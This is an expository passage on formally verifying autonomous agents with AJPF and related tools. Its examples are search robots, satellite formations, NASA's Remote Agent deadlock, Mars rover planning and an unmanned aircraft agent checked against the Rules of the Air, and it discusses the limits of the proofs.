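They therefore ask separately whether a system chooses correctly given its beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are. They consider the first question more important because it distinguishes accidental danger from danger that the agent chose despite having the relevant information. But a robot's sensor error can injure a worker as badly as a wrong choice can, so a safety case needs answers to both questions.

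### A search robot on nine squares

The team's example of a robot searching for a survivor after an earthquake illustrates the difference between proving a belief and proving a fact. The area is a three-by-three grid with one person in it. The robot detects the person only when they are in the same square. It moves from one unchecked square to another, recording each as empty if it sees nobody, until it either sees the person or believes the whole area is empty.

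The only percept is whether the robot can see a person. At each step the environment model randomly supplies this percept or withholds it, without keeping track of where any person might be. With s standing for the searching robot, AJPF proved that

    □ (B_s can_leave → (B_s found ∨ B_s area_empty))

The robot never believes it can leave unless it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. AJPF also proved that the search is thorough:

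    (□ ¬B_s human) → (◇ B_s at(0,0) ∧ ◇ B_s at(0,1) ∧ ... ∧ ◇ B_s at(2,2))

If the robot never believes it sees a person, then for each of the nine squares there is a moment when it believes it is there.

Neither result shows that the robot finds anyone. For that, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

- **The sensors are correct.** At every moment, the robot believes it sees a person if and only if they are in the same square.
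- **Movement is correct.** At every moment, the robot believes it is in a given square if and only if it is really there.
- **The person stays still.** There is one square where the person always is.

These imply that the robot eventually finds the person. If the robot ever believes it sees a person, then the two are in the same square, because the sensors are correct, and the robot has found them. Suppose instead that it never believes this. By the second AJPF result, it at some point believes it is in the person's square. Since movement is correct and the person has not moved, both are in that square. The correct sensors then make the robot believe it sees a person, so this second case is impossible. The team also confirmed the deduction with an automatic theorem prover.

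The proof fails if the person can move. Suppose the robot searches the top left square and leaves, and the person then crawls into it from a square the robot has not yet reached. The robot visits the remaining squares, sees nobody, concludes that the area is empty and leaves the person behind. Its sensors and motors work perfectly, and both properties that AJPF proved are still true. The robot believes the area is empty when it leaves, as the first property requires, but that belief is false.

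The robot's program also gives reason to doubt the assumption about movement. It adds the belief that the robot is in the next square just before sending the command to go there, so the belief is false while the robot is moving. This does no harm on an imaginary grid where moves take no time, but on real rubble a robot that got stuck could go on to record squares as empty without reaching them. AJPF would not detect the problem, because neither property refers to the robot's true position.

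### Combining proofs about several agents

Dennis and colleagues then add a second robot, which lifts rubble off the person when the searching robot sends it a message. They want to show that if the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that the person is free. AJPF could explore both programs together, but each state of one robot can occur alongside many states of the other. The team therefore also checked the robots separately, with l standing for the lifter:

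    □ (B_s found → ◇ B_s sent)
    □ (B_l received → ◇ B_l free)

The searcher always sends a message after finding someone, and the lifter always comes to believe the person is free after receiving one. To connect the two results, the team assumed that messages arrive:

    □ (B_s sent → ◇ B_l received)

Together, the three statements imply the desired result. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component's guarantee supplies what the next component assumes. The separate checks explored 80 states in 25 seconds in total, while checking the two robots together explored 254 states in 78 seconds. The saving should grow with the number of agents, because each added agent multiplies the number of combinations but only adds to the number of separate checks.

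Engineers have to be careful when the assumptions are circular. Suppose each of two robots is guaranteed to reply if the other sends a message. Both guarantees hold even if neither robot ever sends anything, so they do not show that any message will be sent.

The lifter also shows that a strong theorem can be easy to prove because the program is weak. In the first version, the robot decides that the person is free once it has moved some rubble. A better, more careful version keeps lifting until its sensors report that the area is clear. AJPF can no longer prove that this robot will eventually believe the person is free, since the sensors might never report this. It can prove only that the robot will come to intend to free the person, or already believes them free. To prove the original claim, the team had to assume that whenever the robot has this intention, it eventually believes the rubble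 is clear.

Dennis's keynote paper extends the approach to a search-and-rescue rover with two agents, a camera system, a heat sensor, a route planner and a battery monitor. Each component has a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. If the component receives an input while the assumption holds, it must eventually produce an output that satisfies the guarantee. The team used the contracts to prove that if every available plan needs more power than the battery has left, the rover will eventually either adopt a plan to reach the charger or have no route there.

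The team used AJPF for the agents and Event-B, a formal method based on set theory, for the route planner. One step is weaker than it appears from the final theorem, because the contract for the agent that chooses destinations covers any set of positions, but AJPF checked only the positions that the team had written into the environment model.

### Why the search grows and runs slowly

If an agent has *n* percepts that can each be present or absent, the environment model can supply any of 2ⁿ combinations every time the agent acts. After *k* actions there are (2ⁿ)ᵏ possible sequences. The cruise control has four percepts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. That makes 16 combinations at each step and about a trillion sequences after ten actions. AJPF avoids most of this work by recognising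 states it has already explored, but the number of different states can still grow very quickly, a problem known as state explosion. When Dennis and colleagues allowed a satellite's three thrusters to fail, for example, the search grew from 33 states to 16,609 and took more than an hour.

The search robot has only one percept, so a larger grid does not add combinations of inputs. The team checked the first property on four sizes of grid, using a dual-core laptop:

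| Grid | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 52 | 31 seconds |
| 4 × 4 | 87 | 1 minute 38 seconds |
| 5 × 5 | 132 | 4 minutes 48 seconds |
| 6 × 6 | 187 | 14 minutes 6 seconds |

Each extra square adds exactly five states, but the time rises 27-fold when the number of squares rises fourfold. The extra time comes from the GWENDOLEN interpreter, which has to work out which squares are unchecked and whether the whole area is empty. These calculations take longer on a larger grid.

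AJPF is slow partly because it checks the real program. Most model checkers work on a simplified description in which one step may stand for thousands of program instructions. AJPF executes the instructions, including those of the interpreter, to produce each new state. The advantage is that engineers do not have to show that a simplified description matches the agent's code. Dennis and colleagues have tried using AJPF to generate such a description automatically and passing it to a faster model checker. They also suggest removing the parts of the program that cannot affect the property being checked.

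Restricting the environment also saves time. Dennis's keynote paper reports a check of the cruise control with random inputs that covered 4,906 states and took about 32 minutes. The team then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. With these restrictions, the check covered 1,677 states and took about 8 minutes, but the proof applies only if drivers behave as assumed.

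If each extra percept doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more percepts in the same time.

### Proofs about physical motion

Tools for hybrid automata, by contrast, analyse physical motion in detail and usually simplify the decisions, often by treating them as arbitrary choices among the available actions. This can produce false alarms about actions that the real software would never choose. One such tool, PHAVer, can analyse the physical system with a simplified version of the software, or the software with a simplified version of the physical system, much as AJPF works with a simplified environment.

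KeYmaera is a theorem prover for programs that mix discrete decisions with differential equations. It handles more complicated conditions than PHAVer and can prove results for any number of vehicles, but the proofs take time and require skilled users. Luckcuck and colleagues list its use on the navigation of a robotic ground vehicle, and a related tool's use on control algorithms for surgical robots.

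Dennis and colleagues combined AJPF with an existing KeYmaera proof about cars with adaptive cruise control. The proof depends on a formula for a safe distance, which comes from the worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as any car can, at a rate B. The following car accelerates at its maximum rate A throughout the reaction time ε, then brakes at the lowest rate it can rely on, b. If the cars' positions are x_f and x_l and their speeds are v_f and v_l, the following car stops in time if

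    x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B

KeYmaera's model allows the following car to brake at any time, to remain stationary if it has stopped, and to choose any acceleration if this condition holds. A car that obeys these rules does not hit the one in front. The agent also has the goal of driving at the speed limit, and AJPF proved that even with this goal it accelerates only when it believes it is safe to do so. If that belief is always correct, the agent obeys the acceleration rule that the KeYmaera proof requires.

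The combination still leaves gaps. KeYmaera's model requires a moving car to brake when it is too close, whereas the AJPF property only forbids it to accelerate. The KeYmaera proof also depends on a reaction within time ε, and AJPF cannot check deadlines. For convoys of vehicles, Dennis and other colleagues checked timing on simplified versions of the agents in Uppaal, a model checker for automata with clocks. They then checked the full agents in AJPF without timing and proved that the two sets of results could be combined.

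The belief "safe" also has to come from a correct calculation. Dennis and colleagues print the formula without the term εv_f, the distance the following car covers at its existing speed before it reacts. This is probably a misprint, but the error would be serious in a car. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and accelerate at 2, and react in half a second. The full formula requires a gap of about 21 metres, and the printed one requires 35 centimetres. The AJPF proof would be valid with either formula, because it takes the belief "safe" as given.

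### Has the hard part been assumed away?

The main objection to the method is that its proof relies on the assumptions most likely to fail in a collapsed building. The proof that the search robot succeeds takes a few lines once we assume that its sensors and movement are perfect and that the survivor stays still.

Dennis and colleagues reply that any proof about the real world rests on assumptions, and that their method makes those assumptions explicit. In a detailed model of the whole system, assumptions lie deep in the code, where users and even the modellers may not notice them. In the search example, they are part of the theorem, so a reader can see that the result depends on the person staying still and can ask whether that is reasonable.

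The reply is sound but incomplete. The environment model still contains assumptions, including which inputs are possible and when they can change, so the team also publishes the inputs it used for each check of the satellite agents. An explicit assumption can still be false and so hide a fault.

An experiment in Dennis's keynote paper shows the danger and a partial remedy. The cruise control could originally override a driver who tried to accelerate when it was unsafe. After the team removed this protection, the program failed the check with random inputs but still passed when the environment model assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe. The team then ran the faulty program in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time. A runtime monitor, which compared events with the stated assumptions, correctly raised a warning. The team could build the monitor only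 because they had written the assumption down. Someone still has to decide what the car should do after the warning.

### Properties that hold for no good reason

A check can also succeed without showing that the agent works. In logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false, so "whenever the robot finds a person, it sends a message" is true of a robot that never finds anyone, even if its code for sending messages does not work. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true.

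This could easily happen with the search robot. If the environment model never supplied the percept for seeing a person, AJPF would report that the property about messages holds, without ever running the plan that sends them. Engineers who leave out percepts to reduce the number of states run the same risk for every property that depends on those percepts.

The cruise control provides a subtler case. The property in the timed comparison was

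    □ (B_car safe → □ ◇ (B_car safe ∨ B_car braking))

The formula requires that once the car has believed it is safe, it must always eventually either believe this again or believe it is braking. Dennis explains that the team needed the opening condition to exclude runs in which the car never believes it is safe. Losing the belief "safe" triggers the agent's braking plan, so an agent that never had the belief never brakes by itself. The formula is vacuously true on those runs, so the proof gives no assurance about a car whose cruise control starts when it is already too close to the car in front.

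Engineers can test for this by asking the model checker to prove that the trigger never occurs, for example that the robot never believes it has found a person. This check should fail and produce a counterexample, which is a run where the trigger does occur. If the check succeeds, the original property held only because its trigger never occurred. Engineers should also confirm that at least one run satisfies all their assumptions together, because contradictory assumptions can be used to prove anything.

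## Spacecraft controlled by agents

A satellite in low Earth orbit is in contact with a given ground station for only a few minutes of a 90-minute orbit, and must handle faults alone the rest of the time. Satellites that fly in teams must also keep adjusting the distances between them. In *Satellite Control Using Rational Agent Programming* (2010), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues argue that people in a control room cannot make these adjustments in time. They mention APIES, a proposed European mission in which a group of spacecraft would explore the asteroid belt, dividing the asteroids among themselves.

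Operators have traditionally sent spacecraft long lists of timed commands, after checking them on the ground against every known constraint. In 1999 NASA tried giving a spacecraft goals instead.

### The Remote Agent experiment

Remote Agent was AI software that took control of the probe Deep Space 1 in May 1999. Its goals included photographing asteroids for navigation and running the ion engine. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an executive carried out the schedule, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone worked out what had failed and recommended repairs. Because Remote Agent made new plans on board, it would be at level E4 on the ECSS scale.

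*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how, two years before the flight, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center checked part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker. The executive ran many tasks at once, and a task that needed a condition to hold, such as the camera being on, had to lock it in a table so that no other task could change it. The group checked that every task released its locks before it ended, and that if a locked condition stopped holding, every task relying on it would eventually end.

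The model checker SPIN could not read Lisp, the language the executive was written in, so the group rewrote about 3,000 lines of the program as a 500-line model. This took 12 person-weeks, but each run of SPIN took 20 seconds or less. The group found five errors, four of which arose when tasks interrupted each other at unexpected moments. The developers thought testing would probably have missed them.

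One of the errors was in a background task that compared the lock table with the actual state of the spacecraft. When it found nothing wrong, it checked a counter to see whether anything had changed in the meantime. If not, it went to sleep until the next signal. SPIN found the following sequence:

1. The task checks the counter and finds no change, so it is about to sleep.
2. Before it does, a condition on the spacecraft changes. The counter goes up and the program sends a signal, but no task is waiting for it yet.
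3. The task goes to sleep and misses the change.

The group suggested putting the check and the sleep into a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. By seven the next morning it had failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule, and controllers ended the run with about 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives achieved. Two tasks in the executive had deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. One had checked a counter and started waiting just after the signal it needed had arrived. The model checker SPIN had found the same error in a different part of the executive in 1997. After that check, programmers wrote the part that deadlocked in flight. Nobody checked the new code because the group using SPIN aimed to evaluate model checking, not to approve the software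 for flight.

The failure had not occurred in thousands of runs on the ground, according to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999). It depended on exactly when the computer switched between tasks, which testers did not control. A model checker explores every order in which the tasks in its model can interrupt each other, so it checks unlikely orders as well as common ones.

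The Ames group then tried to find the fault without being told where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and the others modelled the suspect part in Java and found the deadlock within a weekend. But members of both teams had recognised the pattern from 1997, which helped them decide where to look. The exercise shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspected error, but it is weaker evidence that the tool would have found the error in the whole program without that help.

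The Remote Agent team had a correction ready within a day or so, but the mission's managers declined to send it. They thought the new code had not been tested enough and the deadlock was unlikely to recur in a short run. On the Friday, the uncorrected software ran a new six-hour scenario and completed the remaining objectives. Before the flight, the team's own review board had also rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, because every change weakened the evidence from earlier tests.

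The managers could accept a known fault partly because ground controllers or separate onboard protection software could switch Remote Agent off with a single command. Nayak and colleagues list this safeguard among the reasons the mission agreed to the experiment.

Translating Lisp by hand was laborious, so the Ames group developed Java PathFinder, the tool that AJPF extends. The first version of Java PathFinder translated Java programs into SPIN's language.

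### Four engines in one satellite

Researchers at Liverpool, Southampton and later Sheffield built the satellite agents whose fuel-line plan appeared earlier. They divided the software into four parts, which they call engines:

- **The physical engine** contains the feedback controllers that fire the thrusters.
- **The continuous engine** does numerical calculations on request, such as finding a path that uses little fuel.
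- **The abstraction engine** translates between those two engines and the agent.
- **The reasoning engine** is the BDI agent that makes the decisions.

The first two run in MATLAB, a standard tool among control engineers, and the other two in a version of GWENDOLEN. *Agent Based Approaches to Engineering Autonomous Space Software* (2010), an early account by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, gives a reason for separating abstraction from reasoning. Sensor data arrives faster than the agent can reason, so an agent that processed every reading itself would fall behind.

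In the team's first case study, a single satellite had to reach and hold a geostationary orbit while its simulated thrusters suffered short circuits, loss of power and burst fuel lines. The satellite recovered and held its position. The second case study, which the team later verified, involved satellites in low Earth orbit that had to form a line or a square. Each satellite had thrusters along the x, y and z axes, and each thruster had two fuel lines. A leader agent with no spacecraft of its own assigned the positions.

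Suppose the leader assigns a satellite the middle position in a line. The satellite's reasoning engine requests a path to that position. The abstraction engine passes the current and target coordinates to the continuous engine, which calculates the path and returns its name. Without examining the path itself, the reasoning engine sends the name to the physical engine, which flies the manoeuvre. When new readings show that the satellite is close enough to its target, the abstraction engine adds the belief close_to(middle). The reasoning engine then switches to a controller that holds the position and reports to the leader.

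If both fuel lines of a thruster fail, this version of the agent has no spare thruster, so it drops its goal, informs the leader and shuts the thrusters off.

The team tested the system in simulation with an extra agent, the "gremlin", which caused hardware failures at chosen moments. They also ran it on model satellites in a laboratory, where they could push a satellite off course by hand and see whether it recovered. These models could move in five of the six ways that a free body in space can move and turn. The team verified the agents with AJPF only after this testing, and they had not written the code with verification in mind.

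### Checking the formation agents

Dennis and colleagues first checked a satellite whose thrusters never fail. They assumed that a request for a path always succeeds eventually, and that following the path eventually makes the agent believe it has arrived. AJPF then proved

    ◇ B_sat maintaining(middle)

meaning that the agent eventually believes it is holding the middle position. They went on to allow failures and to check the leader and its followers, with these results:

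| Agent and situation | What AJPF proved, under the stated assumptions | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, no failures | It eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| Satellite, three thrusters can fail | It eventually believes it is holding its position, or it believes a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Satellite, only thruster x can fail | It eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
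| Follower, no failures | It eventually believes it has reported holding its position | 472 | 3 min 34 s |
| Leader, line | It eventually believes the line is complete | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader, square | It eventually believes the square is complete | 1,892 | 29 min 58 s |
| Leader, square then line | Once it believes the square is complete, it eventually believes the line is | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

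The result for three thrusters is weak because the property is true once the agent believes that a thruster is broken, whatever the agent does next, so the proof does not show that the satellite recovers. To show that, the team also assumed that changing the fuel line always leads the agent to believe the thruster works again, and that a broken thruster never leads it to abort. With three thrusters, the search was then too large to complete in a reasonable time, so they allowed only x to fail. The drop from 16,609 to 2,890 states therefore reflects a different property as well as fewer failures.

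The second of these assumptions weakens the proof more than its name, "no irreparable breaks", suggests. In symbols it is

    □ (B_sat broken(x) → □ ¬B_sat aborted)

The agent adds the belief "aborted" when it gives up. If a programming error made it give up at the first fault without trying the second fuel line, the assumption would be false on that run and the property would be vacuously true. The check on three thrusters would not reveal the error either. Checking a requirement that the agent always try the second line before aborting would test for this error directly.

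The proofs about the leader assume that every satellite it instructs eventually reports that it is in position. The follower check supports this assumption if messages arrive and each satellite successfully plans and flies its path. AJPF also proved that a follower sends this report only when it believes it is holding its assigned position.

The team also wanted to show that the leader never assigns one satellite to two positions. The formula they print is

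    □ B_lead position(ag1, left) → ¬(B_lead position(ag1, middle) ∧ B_lead position(ag1, right))

This formula forbids assigning satellite ag1 to all three positions at once, but still allows it to be assigned to both the left and middle positions. The "and" should be an "or", as it is in the companion formula about two satellites sharing a position. Whether the mistake is in the paper or in the check itself, it shows that engineers need to review the formulas as carefully as the program.

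### Errors that testing had missed

Model checking revealed gaps in the agent's plans, all involving information that changed very quickly. In one case, the agent had already aborted when it learned that another thruster had broken. The team added a plan for this case in which the agent only deletes any record that the thruster was fixed. In another case, the agent had recorded a thruster as fixed and then learned that it was broken again. With the plan added for this case, the agent deletes the record and aborts.

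These cases are plausible in a real satellite. The abstraction engine uses the same pressure threshold to report a thruster as broken and to withdraw the report, so a pressure hovering around that value could switch the belief on and off repeatedly. The gremlin caused failures only at the moments the testers chose, whereas AJPF tried every allowed combination of beliefs each time the agent acted.

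### How much the satellite proofs cover

The checks allowed only a tiny part of the full range of percept combinations. With eight position names, three thrusters and two fuel lines, the abstraction engine can supply at least 25 percepts, which makes about 34 million combinations at each step. The check without failures used two percepts, the check for three thrusters used eight and the check for thruster x used four. In the last two checks, the agent could learn that a thruster was on line 1 but never that it was on line 2. The team also left thruster failures out of every check on the leader and followers to keep the searches manageable. The proofs therefore do not cover how a formation responds when one member fails, although tolerance of such failures is a main reason for using several satellites.

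The team worked out the possible messages by reading the agents' own code. The resulting set excludes messages corrupted in transit or sent by unknown agents, including an attacker who sends false instructions. An operator would need separate protection against these, such as authenticating every command, and separate evidence that the protection works.

The proofs also don't cover the physical, continuous and abstraction engines. If the continuous engine calculated a path through another satellite, the reasoning engine would pass on the path's name as usual, and every property in the table would still hold.

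Finally, the satellite checks assume that reasoning takes no time. Remote Agent failed because a signal arrived after it had tested a condition but before it took the step that depended on the result. The satellite checks would miss a similar error if it depended on a belief changing partway through the agent's reasoning.

### What has flown by 2026

Spacecraft have used onboard autonomy for years, but with little formal proof. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) surveys the main examples from NASA missions. The Autonomous Sciencecraft software analysed images aboard the satellite Earth Observing One and changed its schedule to take more pictures of interesting places. NASA planned a six-month trial but used the software from 2004 to 2017. Three generations of Mars rovers have carried AEGIS, which finds rocks in wide-angle images and points narrower instruments at them.

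Developers relied mainly on testing and expert review. For Earth Observing One, they studied more than 80 ways wrong commands could harm the satellite. They had several layers of software and hardware enforce the same safety rules, so that one layer could stop an error in another. Most projects limited formal methods to static analysers, which scan code for common programming errors without running it. But the Curiosity rover's developers also used SPIN to look for the kind of timing errors that had stopped Remote Agent.

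The most extensive recent example is the onboard planner of the Perseverance rover, which began regular operation on 5 October 2023. Operators previously sent the rover a fixed schedule with generous allowances for time and energy, much of which went unused. The planner now takes a list of activities and constraints and schedules the activities in order of priority, without reconsidering earlier choices. It can start an activity sooner if the previous one ends early, or delay it if the previous one overruns.

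*In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tested the planner against 154 requirements, in 32 groups of tests. Most tests ran the flight software in a simulator at six times normal speed. The rover had already been on Mars for over a year, so the engineers could adapt plans it had carried out there. They also used a nearly identical rover on Earth for complete rehearsals.

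By December 2025 the planner had operated for more than 700 Martian days and was revising its schedule about 16 times a day, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026). Seven hundred Martian days are about 17,000 hours, which is a strong record for a robotic mission but a short one by the standards of aviation. By the testing formula given earlier, even a failure-free record of that length would show with 95 per cent confidence only that failures occur no more than about once in 5,800 hours.

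Some AI planning for the rover still happens on Earth. In December 2025 JPL engineers used a language model to plan two of the rover's drives, as R&D World reported, and simulated the routes before sending them.

Chien's survey gives several reasons why space projects rarely use deeper formal methods. Specifications take great effort to write and may be wrong. Spacecraft software has to handle time, energy and geometry together, which are hard to represent in logic. Exhaustive searches become too large, and few engineers have the expertise to set them up well. The satellite study had at least two of these problems. Its printed formula allows a case it was meant to forbid, and the team had to cut the inputs sharply to finish the searches.

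Chien does not describe any software in the survey as a BDI agent, though the survey covers only NASA missions up to 2022. Dennis and colleagues report running their satellite agents in simulation and in the laboratory, but not in orbit.

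## An unmanned aircraft that must follow the Rules of the Air

Between 2011 and 2014 Matt Webster, Michael Fisher, Neil Cameron and Mike Jump, a group based in north-west England, used the Rules of the Air to specify an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft in simulation. Pilots follow these rules, which cover matters such as which way to turn when two aircraft meet head-on, when an aircraft may taxi and how close it may fly to a building. The satellite team had to write its own requirements because no rulebook covers when a spacecraft should change fuel lines.

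Aviation rules assume a qualified crew, so a manufacturer whose software makes the crew's decisions is also responsible for those decisions. Under UK guidance at the time, an unmanned aircraft should be at least as safe as a piloted one, behave equivalently, and fit in with other airspace users and air traffic control. The group addressed equivalent behaviour by checking that the agent obeys the rules a pilot must obey.

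### Three rules and a planted error

In 2011 Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, began with three rules from the UK's Rules of the Air, which run to about 15,000 words:

- Two aircraft approaching each other head-on must both turn right.
- An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left, unless it has other instructions.
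- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

They chose the first two rules partly because they can conflict. An aircraft that meets another head-on near an aerodrome cannot obey both, so the agent prioritises avoiding the collision.

The group wrote the agent twice, first as simple if-then rules for the model checker SPIN and then as 44 GWENDOLEN plans for AJPF. Both versions satisfied all three rules. Each check took milliseconds in SPIN and minutes or hours in AJPF. The group still preferred GWENDOLEN for later work, because it made complicated decisions easier to program and the checked program could fly the simulated aircraft directly.

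Removing the priority for avoiding collisions tested whether the method would catch a realistic mistake. The agent then began turning right to avoid the other aircraft and immediately turned left to follow its planned course. AJPF found the error when it checked the head-on rule.

A good pilot sometimes breaks that rule. If the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, into the space you would enter by turning right, so it is safer to turn left too. The group added plans for this case. The improved agent then violated the original property, so they changed it to require a right turn only if the other aircraft intended to turn right or its intention was unknown. The group used AJPF to confirm that the agent complied.

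Pilots call this kind of judgement airmanship. It makes the rulebook harder to use as a specification, because somebody has to decide which exceptions are legitimate and write each one down.

### The Executive

The group's later papers describe a larger agent, the Executive, which flies a virtual aircraft called VEC123. The Executive takes the aircraft through these flight phases: waiting at the ramp, taxiing, holding short of the runway, lining up, taking off, cruising, approaching, landing and taxiing to the ramp at the destination. If another aircraft comes too close during the cruise, the Executive switches to a phase called "emergency avoid".

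It gets its information from seven subsystems:

| Subsystem | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Air traffic control | Clearances and instructions |
| Detect-and-avoid | Alerts about nearby aircraft |
| Environment | Weather, closed airspace and aerodrome notices |
| Fuel | The fuel level |
| Navigation | The aircraft's position |
| Planner | Detailed routes |
| Vehicle | The health of the aircraft and its flight phase |

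The Executive polls these subsystems, checking each in turn for new information. This keeps the agent from receiving more messages than it can handle and reduces the number of states that AJPF must explore. But an urgent alert has to wait until the Executive next polls the subsystem that raised it.

One plan from an earlier version, printed in Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, looks like this with its names simplified:

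    +intruder_alert : { B phase(X) } ← +phase(avoid), +store(X), send(avoid_on)

When an alert arrives, the agent records the new phase, stores the old one to return to later, and sends a command to the flight control system. The agent does not work out how sharply to turn. In the later version, the planner calculates a route around the other aircraft and the flight control system flies it.

The group assumed that a remote pilot could always take over, but did not include the pilot in the checks.

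### Turning English into logic

The fullest account, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014), lists 23 properties. Eight come from the Rules of the Air. The other 15 concern airmanship and are based on interviews with experts.

The rule about permission to taxi became

    □ (B taxiing → B taxi_clearance_given)

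so the Executive never believes it is taxiing unless it believes it has clearance. Two more formulas cover lining up and taking off in the same way.

For an aircraft on a collision course, the property is

    □ (B intruder → ◇ B phase(avoid))

Whenever the Executive believes there is an intruder, it must eventually believe it is in the "emergency avoid" phase.

The third example concerns notices of closed airspace, such as a warning about a smoke cloud. The simpler of two versions requires that after such a notice the Executive eventually believes it has put a diversion into effect. The stronger version spells out the steps:

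    □ (B notice → ◇ (A request_route ∧ ◇ (B route_received ∧ ◇ A enact_route)))

The Executive must request a new route from the planner, then receive one, then instruct the aircraft to follow it. Each "eventually" is nested inside the previous one, so the steps must happen in that order. The formula also refers to actions the agent takes, whereas the simpler version refers only to a belief about them.

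In the plan above, the agent adds the belief that it is in the avoidance phase and sends the command in two separate steps. If a programmer left out the command, the agent would still acquire the belief and satisfy the formula for the intruder property, even though the aircraft would fly straight on.

### How much of each rule survives

The intruder formula represents three rules. The first requires a right turn in a head-on encounter. The second requires the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision, even when flying with clearance. The third forbids flying close enough to another aircraft to create a danger of collision. Webster and colleagues argue that one formula is enough because the Executive can respond to an intruder only by changing phase. This is true of their design, but "all possible measures" then means only the measures the designers provided. A human pilot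 might also slow down, descend or call air traffic control.

The right turn has disappeared from the formula altogether. It now depends on the planner, which the group assumed would always choose a suitable route. The 2011 version did mention the direction:

    □ (B approaching → B direction(right))

But in the plan printed with the formula, the agent sets its direction to the right before it records that something is approaching. An agent that ignored the sensor's alert would never record the approach, so it would satisfy the formula vacuously. A stronger property would begin with the alert instead of the agent's record.

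"Eventually" sets no deadline, so the intruder formula would allow the Executive to begin avoiding an aircraft only after a collision. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 150 knots each would meet about 40 seconds after the sensor detects the intruder 20,000 feet away. The group suggested using a model checker with clocks for such requirements. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023), which reviews this work, describes logics that attach time limits to the operators, so that an engineer can write "within T seconds" instead of "eventually". Some rules are harder to translate. For example, aircraft must clear the landing area as soon as possible after landing, and no single time limit suits every landing.

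The clearance formulas have a different gap. They cover taxiing before departure but not taxiing after landing, which the Executive treats as a separate phase. In the plans that the group prints for this phase, the Executive requests its fuel level, its position and a taxi route, then starts to taxi without asking air traffic control for permission. The rule also applies after landing, so compliance at the destination depends on another assumption, that the planner offers only routes for which the aircraft has clearance.

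Other translations are stricter than the original rules. One rule forbids an aircraft from setting out for certain aerodromes if it cannot contact them by radio and the forecast there is poor, but the formula requires such an aircraft to stay at the ramp for ever, even if the weather improves. Another property requires the Executive to keep its goal of completing the mission until it believes the mission is complete. The group acknowledges that it may be better to let an agent give up on an impossible mission.

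Seven of the airmanship properties are about paying attention. A pilot must heed air traffic control, watch the fuel and keep track of position, and each of these duties became a requirement that the Executive keep polling the relevant subsystem. Other properties have to show that the Executive acts sensibly on the data it gets back. The list also requires that the Executive eventually stop trying to complete a mission it has already completed, which no examiner would think of testing in a human pilot.

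Sogokon and colleagues point out that the approach depends on the formulas capturing what the rules mean and the model representing the real aircraft faithfully. They add that engineers cannot yet formalise regulations that refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do.

### Adding distances to the model

The first environment model sends the Executive messages such as "intruder", but it contains no distances, aircraft positions or speeds. One rule says that an aircraft must not fly within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure, and the group also applied it to other aircraft in flight. With the first model, they could check only that the Executive responds to an alert about the 500-foot limit, not whether the response keeps the aircraft far enough away.

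They therefore built a second model from a flight simulation. In the simulated encounter, VEC123 is cruising in a straight line when another aircraft approaches head-on and does not try to avoid it. The sensor detects the intruder at 20,000 feet. VEC123 turns right, continues until the intruder is out of range, and turns left to resume its route. The group recorded the headings and the time between the turns, and used them in a simple model that tracks each aircraft's latitude, longitude, speed and heading. Both aircraft stay at a constant altitude.

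AJPF could then check

    □ ¬ B separation_unsafe

An agent that cannot detect danger would normally satisfy such a formula. Here, though, the environment model calculates the true distance and gives the agent this belief exactly when the distance is below 500 feet, so within the model the property is about the actual separation.

With the sensor range fixed at 20,000 feet, the model has only one possible run. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that verifying it may look like an ordinary test, although AJPF checks every step of the run against the formula. To cover more cases, they had AJPF check 1,001 encounters, varying the sensor range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre. The property held in all of them. The closest approach was 944 feet at the shortest range and 1,129 feet at the longest.

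In the flight simulator, with a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the two aircraft passed 820 feet apart, 309 feet closer than in the model. The group suspected that the difference came from how the turns were modelled. In the model, VEC123 changed heading by 10.6 degrees instantly, whereas the simulated aircraft turned at 0.83 degrees per second and needed about 13 seconds. When they added this turn rate to the model, its closest approach fell to 929 feet. They suggested that the remaining 109 feet might come partly from the time the aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which the model still left out. AJPF checked the revised model over the same sensor ranges, and the property held again.

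Even after the correction, the model overestimates the separation, which could make an unsafe encounter look safe. The group compared the model with the simulator only at the longest sensor range. In the original model, shortening the range to 16,700 feet reduced the separation by 185 feet. If the same happened in the simulator, the aircraft would pass about 635 feet apart. That would still satisfy the rule, but with a margin of 135 feet, compared with 444 feet in the original model.

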